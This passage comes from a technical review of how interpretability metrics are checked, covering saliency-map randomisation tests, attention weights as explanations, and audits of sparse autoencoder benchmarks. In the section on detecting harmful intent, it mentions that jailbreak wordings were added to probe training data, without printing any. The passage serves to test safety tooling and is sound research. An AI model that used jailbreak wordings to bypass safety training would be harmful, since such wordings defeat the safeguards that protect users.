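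$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,P(t \mid x),$$

and the original test covers only one ordinary task out of this sum.

They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of the image. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. It reached about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each marked both photographs for the random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. They got similar results with digits that had shapes added or their lower half missing.

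The methods could have failed this test, as an edge detector would have by marking the baboon as well. Yona and Greenfeld also derived a new prediction from their objection and found that it held, which is what Lakatos required of a progressive adjustment. But they relied on visual comparison of example maps, which Adebayo's group had warned against, and they set no failing score. A method can also pass their test if its maps change on one specially designed task, even if they never change on ordinary photographs. They conceded that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, and that their version of the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

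So they refuted the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but the narrower finding that its maps of many ordinary images look the same for a trained and a random network still holds. Their objection also doesn't explain why the plain gradient maps changed when Adebayo's group tested them on the same photographs. If the correct map was the same for both networks, those maps shouldn't have changed either.

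Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) gave a likely reason in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a conflict between the randomisation test and another metric, the occlusion test, in which researchers cover the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how far the model's score drops. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the occlusion test but did worse on the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another saliency method, showed the same pattern.

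Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the score almost zero, about the best result a method can get. A program that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore pass. Adebayo's group had already found this in its calibration, where it compared gradient maps with noise to show that a high similarity means something. The same figures show that a low similarity may mean very little. Gradients in this kind of network behave statistically much like noise, so plain gradients had an advantage.

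An accurate map should keep some of its structure when researchers randomise a network from the top. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. Strongly active regions also tend to stay influential. If two regions have equally many active units, but those in one region are ten times as active, then by a theorem in the paper, a random layer above them gives the weaker region the larger contribution at most about 3% of the time.

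Several members of Binder's group had helped invent LRP, and several had proposed the original occlusion test. The test was public before the dispute, but the group could have guessed how LRP would do on it, and they modified it for their comparison. They also admitted that the test creates unnatural images and that the result depends on how one alters the patches. So the occlusion scores are only moderate evidence that LRP is better.

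The argument about noise is much stronger, because anyone can check it without knowing how LRP scored, and it gives reason to discount the good scores of plain gradients as well as the bad scores of LRP. Binder and colleagues were justified in concluding that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They proposed no new randomisation test, only some refinements that they thought would be hard to define for networks in general.

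Their correction doesn't explain away guided backpropagation's failure either. The argument about lower layers applies only while some learned layers remain, but the X-ray maps were the same when none did. Since noise passes the test and an edge detector fails it, the test is useful for rejecting a method, but passing it is little evidence in a method's favor.

Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments that measured whether saliency maps help people understand a model, which none of these tests does. In one, people who saw the maps were no better at predicting a model's answers to questions about pictures. In the other, the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images.

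### Attention weights as explanations

In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, a recurrent network typically read a text word by word in both directions and produced a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word. An attention mechanism then gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the final layer received only the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Researchers often coloured each word by its attention weight and presented the picture as an explanation. If a classifier labelled a film review negative and gave the word "waste" a large weight, a reader might conclude that "waste" had caused the label.

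Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading with two experiments. First, they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output after they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The results for deletion were similar.

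As a control, they also tested a simpler model that processes each word separately. Its average $\tau$ with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, so attention can score well on this metric. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the trouble, because it mixes information from the whole text into the numbers for each word. The weight on "waste" may therefore partly reflect other words. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the comparison on hospital notes and again found only a modest correlation for recurrent networks.

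In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In the review with "waste", they found weights that concentrated on "was" and left the output the same. Shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Many texts in every dataset allowed very different weights. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words probably decided the outcome.

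Like Adebayo's group, Jain and Wallace had no score that counted as failing. They acknowledged that how strong the correlations should be is subjective, and that gradients aren't a gold standard. They also recognised that a prediction might have several good explanations, in which case an alternative set of weights wouldn't refute the original one.

### Four replacement tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the correlation experiment convincing but objected to the second experiment. The network had learned its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. An average film review in their data had 179 words, so there were many ways to combine the words into a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention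 is meant to provide *an* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

They proposed four tests. The first checks whether the model needs attention at all. They trained models with equal weights on every word and compared their F1 scores with those of models using learned attention. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Equal weights lowered the score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, but for business and world news only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news dataset and a dataset of newsgroup posts, since attention that makes no difference is a poor test case. The argument is sound, but they applied it unevenly. The score fell by 0.008 on the newsgroup posts, which they dropped, and by 0.009 on single sentences from film reviews, which they kept as a borderline case. Dropping the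 newsgroup posts also doesn't change the fact that anyone who had used attention to explain their classification would have been misled.

For the second test, they retrained the model from eight different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for the film-review sentences. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, so the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable. The original experiment lacked this baseline, and adding it was a clear improvement. But it also shows that the weights are an unreliable explanation for those patients, because a model trained from a different random starting point would have given a different one.

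In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees one word at a time, and measured how well it learned the task. They compared four sets of weights: the recurrent model's attention, equal weights, weights that the simple network learned by itself, and adversarial weights from their fourth test. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
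|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's attention weights beat equal weights on all four datasets and the adversarial weights on three. The gap for diabetes somewhat overstates attention's advantage, because the model that supplied those adversarial weights had an F1 score of only 0.690. Attention could have failed this test and didn't, so the weights aren't arbitrary. But the test measures whether attention picks out words that are useful for the task, even to another network, while Jain and Wallace had asked whether those words led the original model to its prediction.

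The fourth test is the direct replacement for the disputed experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while using different attention. For each text, the training minimised

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term is the distance between the two predictions, the second rewards a difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They explained that Jain and Wallace would be right that attention is easy to manipulate if the weights could change a lot before the predictions diverged, and wrong if the predictions diverged after only a small change.

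On most of the datasets, the result favoured Jain and Wallace. For full film reviews, a second model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention (a divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69). For film-review sentences, the attention could change almost without limit with no loss of performance. The alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration. But they confirmed that alternatives exist, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful account of how a model reached its output.

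They designed all four tests after seeing the original results, so the timing criterion again isn't met. The fourth test still deserves a lot of trust, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the outcome and they published a result that went largely against their paper's title. It is a warranted correction of the experiment, and the main finding still holds, with a smaller effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also narrowed the claim. They distinguished faithful explanations, which describe how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which give people a sensible reason for it. They argued that alternative weights don't refute attention as a plausible explanation. This is true, but it concedes much of what Jain and Wallace wanted to show, since they had tested attention as a faithful explanation. Defending attention as plausible also requires studies of human judgement, which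 neither paper included. The narrower claim did not change the result of the correlation experiment, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted.

### How researchers use these tests now

The randomisation test has become a routine check. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient, which fits the conclusion of Binder's group. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, cites that group's critique in its entry for the test, along with later work by Hedström and others on revising it. The basic procedure it describes is still to randomise the weights, recompute the explanation and measure its similarity to the original.

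Inventors of new methods now often run the test themselves. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight of a network and compared its maps with the originals on 100 photographs. The maps correlated at 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reported a bad result for one of its own methods, SplitLRP, whose maps from before and after three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with each other. The paper called the test a complementary diagnostic and noted its known shortcomings. This description is reasonable, but it also makes the bad result easier to accept.

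Other researchers still use the test in a way that Binder's group advised against. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers and compared models of different sizes by how much their maps changed. A larger change might mean that the maps depend more on learned weights, or that they are noisier.

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a new explanation method whose maps, before and after full randomisation, have a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests failure. The other measures suggest the opposite: the rank correlation is −0.163, and the top tenth of the image regions overlap by 0.109, about what chance would produce. The researchers explain that smooth maps inflate the cosine, which is true whether or not it helps their method, and they report every measure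 for the rival methods too. They also write that integrated gradients is the most sensitive method on all four measures, but their figures contradict this, since its overlap of 0.225 is twice that of the new method.

Researchers now trust attention less as an explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Attention to "Do not" was the same whether the model obeyed or failed, and attention to the forbidden word was almost the same. According to the paper, attention weights show how a model routes information, but not directly whether it uses that information. The 2019 experiments don't settle the matter for current language models, because they tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Current models have many layers that mix information between words, so the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected could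 well be worse.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a form for researchers to fill in whenever they introduce a metric for explanations. They would name the property the metric is meant to capture, list known failures, and describe how a method could score well without having that property. They would also say which metric takes priority if two disagree, and why. If Adebayo's group had filled in this form, describing how a method could score well undeservedly might have led them to notice that random noise passes. But the form has no field for a failing score, and only people who introduce a metric have to complete it. A team that scores poorly on one established metric and switches to another wouldn't have to fill in anything.

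## Experiments that check the metrics used for sparse autoencoders

Several researchers who criticised the tests of saliency maps had helped invent the maps that did badly in them. Their objections were sometimes right, but readers had reason to check them with extra care. An experiment on the metric itself is easier to trust, because researchers can run it without first deciding which method ought to win. Several groups have now run such experiments on the metrics used to judge sparse autoencoders.

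### What the metrics measure

The oldest approach sets reconstruction against sparsity. Researchers count how many latents are active on an average token, a number called L0, and often measure reconstruction by the explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activations. Comparisons are fair only between SAEs with a similar L0 (the average number of active latents per input), since an SAE with more active latents can reconstruct more.

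In automated scoring, a language model applies a latent's label to new texts in one of three ways. In *detection*, the model predicts which texts activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In *simulation*, it estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

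Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can represent a human-named concept. Researchers choose the $k$ latents that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, then train a classifier on those latents alone. The detection test that Lexicon failed in the invented example was sparse probing with $k=1$. The benchmark suite SAEBench uses five datasets for sparse probing, and a later addition, sae-probes, uses 113.

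Two other SAEBench metrics measure how removing latents affects a probe. For *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biased data in which, say, all the doctors are men and everybody else is a woman, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. They switch off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. The score is the accuracy this restores, as a share of the accuracy lost to the bias. For *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), they train a probe for each of four professions and switch off the $N$ latents that matter most to one of the probes. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three.

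RAVEL applies a similar idea to the language model's own output. Researchers edit latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language spoken there. Another score measures absorption, the fault in which a "mammal" latent fails to activate on pigs.

### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its metrics: sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated scoring and RAVEL. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one fault, so his audit doesn't show how reliable that score is.

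He began with noise. He took a published SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B and ran each metric on it five times, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, two SAEs need to differ by about

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

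before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

Next he compared the metrics' scores with the true quality of 35 SAEs of five types, which he trained on the synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the directions. He measured true quality by how closely the latents' directions matched the planted ones and by how accurately the latents fired when a planted concept was present. He used a generous standard, counting a metric as successful if it tracked either measure.

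Finally, he trained four very different SAEs on Gemma and scored each at 28 points during training. Dividing the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next gives a signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, the differences between SAEs are no bigger than the jitter.

The table gives some of his results. The correlations are rank correlations with the match between directions, and they cover only the concepts that the SAEs had room for.

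| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with truth | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | not tested | 2.6 |
| Automated scoring | 0.839 | 0.016 | not tested | 1.8 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
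| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The evidence against TPP is very strong. At its standard setting, which removes ten latents, the smallest reliable difference between scores is larger than the average score, and the scores have no relation to the ground truth. With 50 or more latents removed, all four SAEs scored worse the longer they trained.

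SCR is a less simple case, because at its standard setting it did track the SAEs' true quality on the main synthetic data. But 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary made of the planted directions. When Chanin removed 500 latents instead of ten, the correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Scores also fell during training for two of the four Gemma SAEs, even with ten latents removed. Chanin calls such a decline a red flag, but this assumes that training improves the dictionary. The main sign of improvement is better reconstruction, which is itself a proxy. The perfect dictionary's poor score is stronger evidence against SCR because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

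Sae-probes did best overall, which Chanin attributes to its many datasets and the way it tunes its classifiers. But most SAE papers compare similar SAEs, and almost every metric was poor at telling those apart. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On many of the others, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant scored best in each round of training. Measurement theory predicts this, because a metric is less reliable when the things it compares are nearly alike.

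The metrics also agreed less when ranking the four variants. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. Such low agreement makes it too easy to get a favorable result by switching metrics. If four variants are equally good and eight metrics rank them independently, a team has a 90% chance of finding at least one metric that ranks its own variant first.

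Chanin also damaged an SAE on purpose. He shuffled its decoder, the layer that rebuilds the activations, so that each latent fired at the right times but contributed the wrong direction. Sae-probes gave 0.881 before and after, and automated scoring 0.790 before and after. Sparse probing barely moved. These metrics only use information about when latents fire. RAVEL, by contrast, fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. (TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but its scores are so noisy that this could be chance.)

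Sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, can't detect a fault that would make an SAE useless for steering, although one of the two metrics that Chanin rejects can detect it. Sae-probes is a good choice for comparing how well SAEs isolate known concepts, but a high score isn't evidence that increasing a latent's activation will have the effect its label suggests.

### Random models and random dictionaries

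The randomisation test for saliency maps has a close equivalent for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the overall scale of the trained weights, and others were the models before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

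They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which fits other researchers' earlier finding that label scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

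The label scores did not capture a difference between the latents of trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer.

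This explains how the random models could score so well. If a latent fires on the word "bridge" and its label says so, the label should score highly whether or not the network has learned anything. Language is already sparse, since any one text uses few of the possible words, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAE might then describe the random network correctly.

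The result therefore counts against using a high average label score as evidence that an SAE has found concepts *the model learned*, since SAEs score about as high when there is nothing learned to find. It doesn't count against using label scores to measure how well a label predicts a latent's activity.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three handicapped versions:

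- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and training can't change them.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires are random, and training can adjust only the threshold for firing and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

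Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on the standard metrics. Their conclusion holds best for the soft-frozen version. In one type of SAE, that version had a label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, and its RAVEL score was as good or better. In another type, its explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for full training. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on both reconstruction and RAVEL. They scored about 0.6 on each, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL.

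The soft-frozen version isn't very random, however. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this SAE had a lot of room to learn, and its good scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than the word "frozen" suggests.

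The frozen decoder matched full training on sparse probing, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, as Chanin's experiment with the shuffled decoder shows, and training could still improve the encoder, so the match is less surprising. The frozen encoder is the better test for this metric. It scored 0.65, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. When Chanin randomized all of an SAE's weights, its sae-probes score fell from 0.881 to 0.745.

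Training does improve scores on these metrics, but an SAE with random weights already scores close to 0.75, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If a paper reports sparse probing without a random baseline, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from what the SAE learned.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

Random baselines show how a metric scores a bad SAE. Another check is whether someone could answer the test items correctly without doing the task. Chen (2026) ran this check on automated scoring in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

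The main data were fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of the small language model GPT-2. For each latent, a run had twenty short texts that activated it and five that didn't. The pipeline had cut nearly all the activating texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token 91% of the time. The marks almost always included that token in the activating texts and almost never did in the others.

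Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and accepts an item whenever the ninth token carries a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, because the non-activating texts carried more of them.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in the non-activating texts were actually at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so its result is more secure.

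A simple bound shows how to repair the items. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the pattern of marks differs between the two kinds of text. If somebody draws the marks for both kinds from the same distribution, TV is 0 and such a rule can do no better than a coin toss. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test a set of items that uses it.

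The flaw takes a different form in an older OpenAI dataset about single neurons, where the texts that activate a neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity on the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 could not have exploited the order of the texts because it had not seen it.

Chen preregistered several analyses and their decision rules, including the two fuzzing rules, their extension to the 500 latents, and a test of whether the flaw had done any harm. Chen added the rule about the first five texts and the check with random positions later, and marks both as post hoc. Chen promises to release the preregistrations on publication, but until then readers cannot check Chen's account of them.

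Chen tested for harm by checking whether the flaw changes which latents appear to have good explanations. Chen used a commercial decision model called Jev to score 49 latents twice, once on the stored texts and once on new texts cut at random offsets. The position of the peak gives no clue in the new texts, so Chen treated those scores as clean. Chen would have declared harm if the stored scores had correlated significantly more strongly with the position cue than with the clean scores. Instead, their rank correlation was 0.73 with the clean scores and 0.51 with the cue. The preregistered verdict was that the confound was present but harm to the ranking was not shown.

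Chen cautions that this isn't evidence of no harm. In a later simulation with invented rankings, the rule detected harm every time only when the position cue made up at least 70% of the score, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The language models rarely followed the cue when it disagreed with the right answer, but there were only 16 such stored items per model, too few to settle the matter. Two further preregistered tests didn't meet their criteria for harm either. One tested whether the cue changes which explanation looks best, and the other tested whether a scorer trained on the stored texts would rely on shortcuts.

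The study therefore casts more doubt on the absolute values of these scores than on their ranking. An accuracy of 0.84 can't show that an explanation is good when a rule that doesn't use the explanation gets 0.97 on the same items, but latents with higher scores may still have better explanations. On the clean texts, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations swapped between latents, so automated scoring can work when the items are sound. Chen proposes that researchers report the best score achievable without the explanation next to every result, which takes little effort and would have exposed the flaw immediately.

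### From a good score to a causal claim

Even a sound score may not support the conclusion that a paper draws from it. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists are expected to do. For example, a researcher who concludes from a successful steering experiment that the model itself uses a latent as a unit must assume that the SAE has found the model's own units and not one of many possible ways of dividing up its activations. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one, which makes that assumption doubtful.

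One coder read ten well-known papers. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation separate from causal claims. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them to some extent. Two coders then rated 30 papers and found that 19 or 26 of them used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

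These counts are rough. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how common the practice is. The coders agreed about substitution with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the 30 papers, they worked only from abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu say their most robust finding is that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. Their coding wasn't a severe test of this, because someone who reads only abstracts would hardly ever discover such a section. The reading of the ten papers is better evidence, although the sample is small and the results depend on one person's judgement.

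However, their argument doesn't need the counts. It is close to Kane's view that a score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions that somebody should write down. The shuffled decoder illustrates this, because a team using one could report an excellent sae-probes score and wrongly claim that its latents control the model's behaviour.

### When a check justifies dropping a metric

A team that wants to abandon TPP can now point out that the metric is too noisy at its standard setting and doesn't track the ground truth in the only setting where it is known. These reasons would hold even if the team's SAE had come first on TPP, so they pass the reversal question, provided that the team also stops claiming any wins on TPP that it has already published.

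How well the results of a synthetic test apply to real models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble a real model. Chanin repeated his comparison on three variants of his synthetic data, changing how often concepts occur or how much their strength varies. At its standard setting, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another, though each figure comes from only five SAEs. A researcher who tested only the variant with the 0.90 correlation might have recommended SCR.

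Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, with 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of four SAE types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions, while the fourth recovered 99.9%. This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues add that a more realistic setting would be harder, because real concepts are correlated. But their setting is harder than reality in one respect. If $k$ random directions are active in $n$ dimensions, their combined overlap with any other direction is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$. That is 0.45 in their data, and between 0.19 and 0.37 for the SAEs they trained on Gemma, which had 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The planted directions may therefore be harder to tell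 apart than a real model's concepts, and the failure rate may not apply to real models.

Chanin's audit offers some support to both sides of the Lexicon dispute. The team dismissed detection as the wrong test, but sparse probing, which tests detection, was among the better metrics he examined. The audit did not cover steering, which the team prefers. The closest metric it covered was RAVEL's score for changing a chosen fact, which had a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 1.

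But the team also suspected that medical advice is a blend of several concepts, and Chanin's synthetic data included blends, such as "concept A or concept B". With one latent allowed, sparse probing's correlation with the truth was 0.70 for single concepts and 0.48 for blends. With 16 latents allowed, it rose to 0.87 for blends. If those data are a fair guide, allowing Lexicon only one entry made the critics' test less informative for blends, which is what the team suspected medical advice to be. The critics could rerun the test with 16 entries on the same messages and compare the result with that of a random dictionary of the same size.

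## Sparse autoencoders: the negative results and the replies

The invented Lexicon dispute resembles a real one from early 2025. Between January and March, three studies tested SAEs on concepts that people had named in advance, and simpler methods performed better. Defenders replied that the tests measured the wrong thing, that SAEs were meant for something else, or that the testers had used the wrong latents.

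### A task chosen to suit SAEs

Smith and colleagues said they had tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent because they wanted a task that was objectively measurable, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. A linear probe can use every direction in the activations, so it may learn patterns that separate the training examples only by accident. They thought a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would be less likely to do this and would work better on unfamiliar prompts. Ideally the SAE probe would beat the linear probe, but they would also have been encouraged if it came close while working in a clearly different way.

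Their training data mixed harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to bypass a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks absent from the training data and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

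The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage.

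The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower if the SAE had extra training on chat data. Since this probe could use every direction, the lower score suggests the SAE discarded relevant information.

Afterwards, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Their original argument assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts. Suppose instead that it is the equal sum of $m$ concepts whose directions are at right angles, and that the dictionary contains all of them. The best direction that a probe can build from only $k$ of them has a cosine similarity with the true direction of

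$$\sqrt{k/m}.$$

With 20 latents out of 100, that is 0.45. A linear probe with enough data could find the exact direction, so a perfect dictionary would perform worse than the probe.

The SAE may also have lacked some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may have had equally good latents for accidental patterns, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the latents for the real concepts. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

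So the test meets the timing criterion, but the argument for it was weaker than the team had believed. The team had built Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models that the other two negative studies also tested, so the result hurt its own work. It could have used this doubt about the test to dismiss the result, but it made SAE research a lower priority instead. It said that the probing results alone would not have justified this, and cited other groups' failures with SAEs and known faults such as feature absorption. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat baselines.

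### 113 classification tasks

Any single task might happen to suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included recognising happy tweets, telling whether a headline had made the front page, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on this study, so the two results are not fully independent.

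The study asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had other methods. For each task, the researchers trained five standard classifiers on the activations, chose the one with the best score on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

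$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*_{B}\big),$$

where $m^*$ is the method with the best validation score in the set. Picking the winner on the test data would have let SAEs win some tasks by luck. With this design, $\Delta$ is negative when an SAE probe looks best in validation and then does worse than the baseline it displaced.

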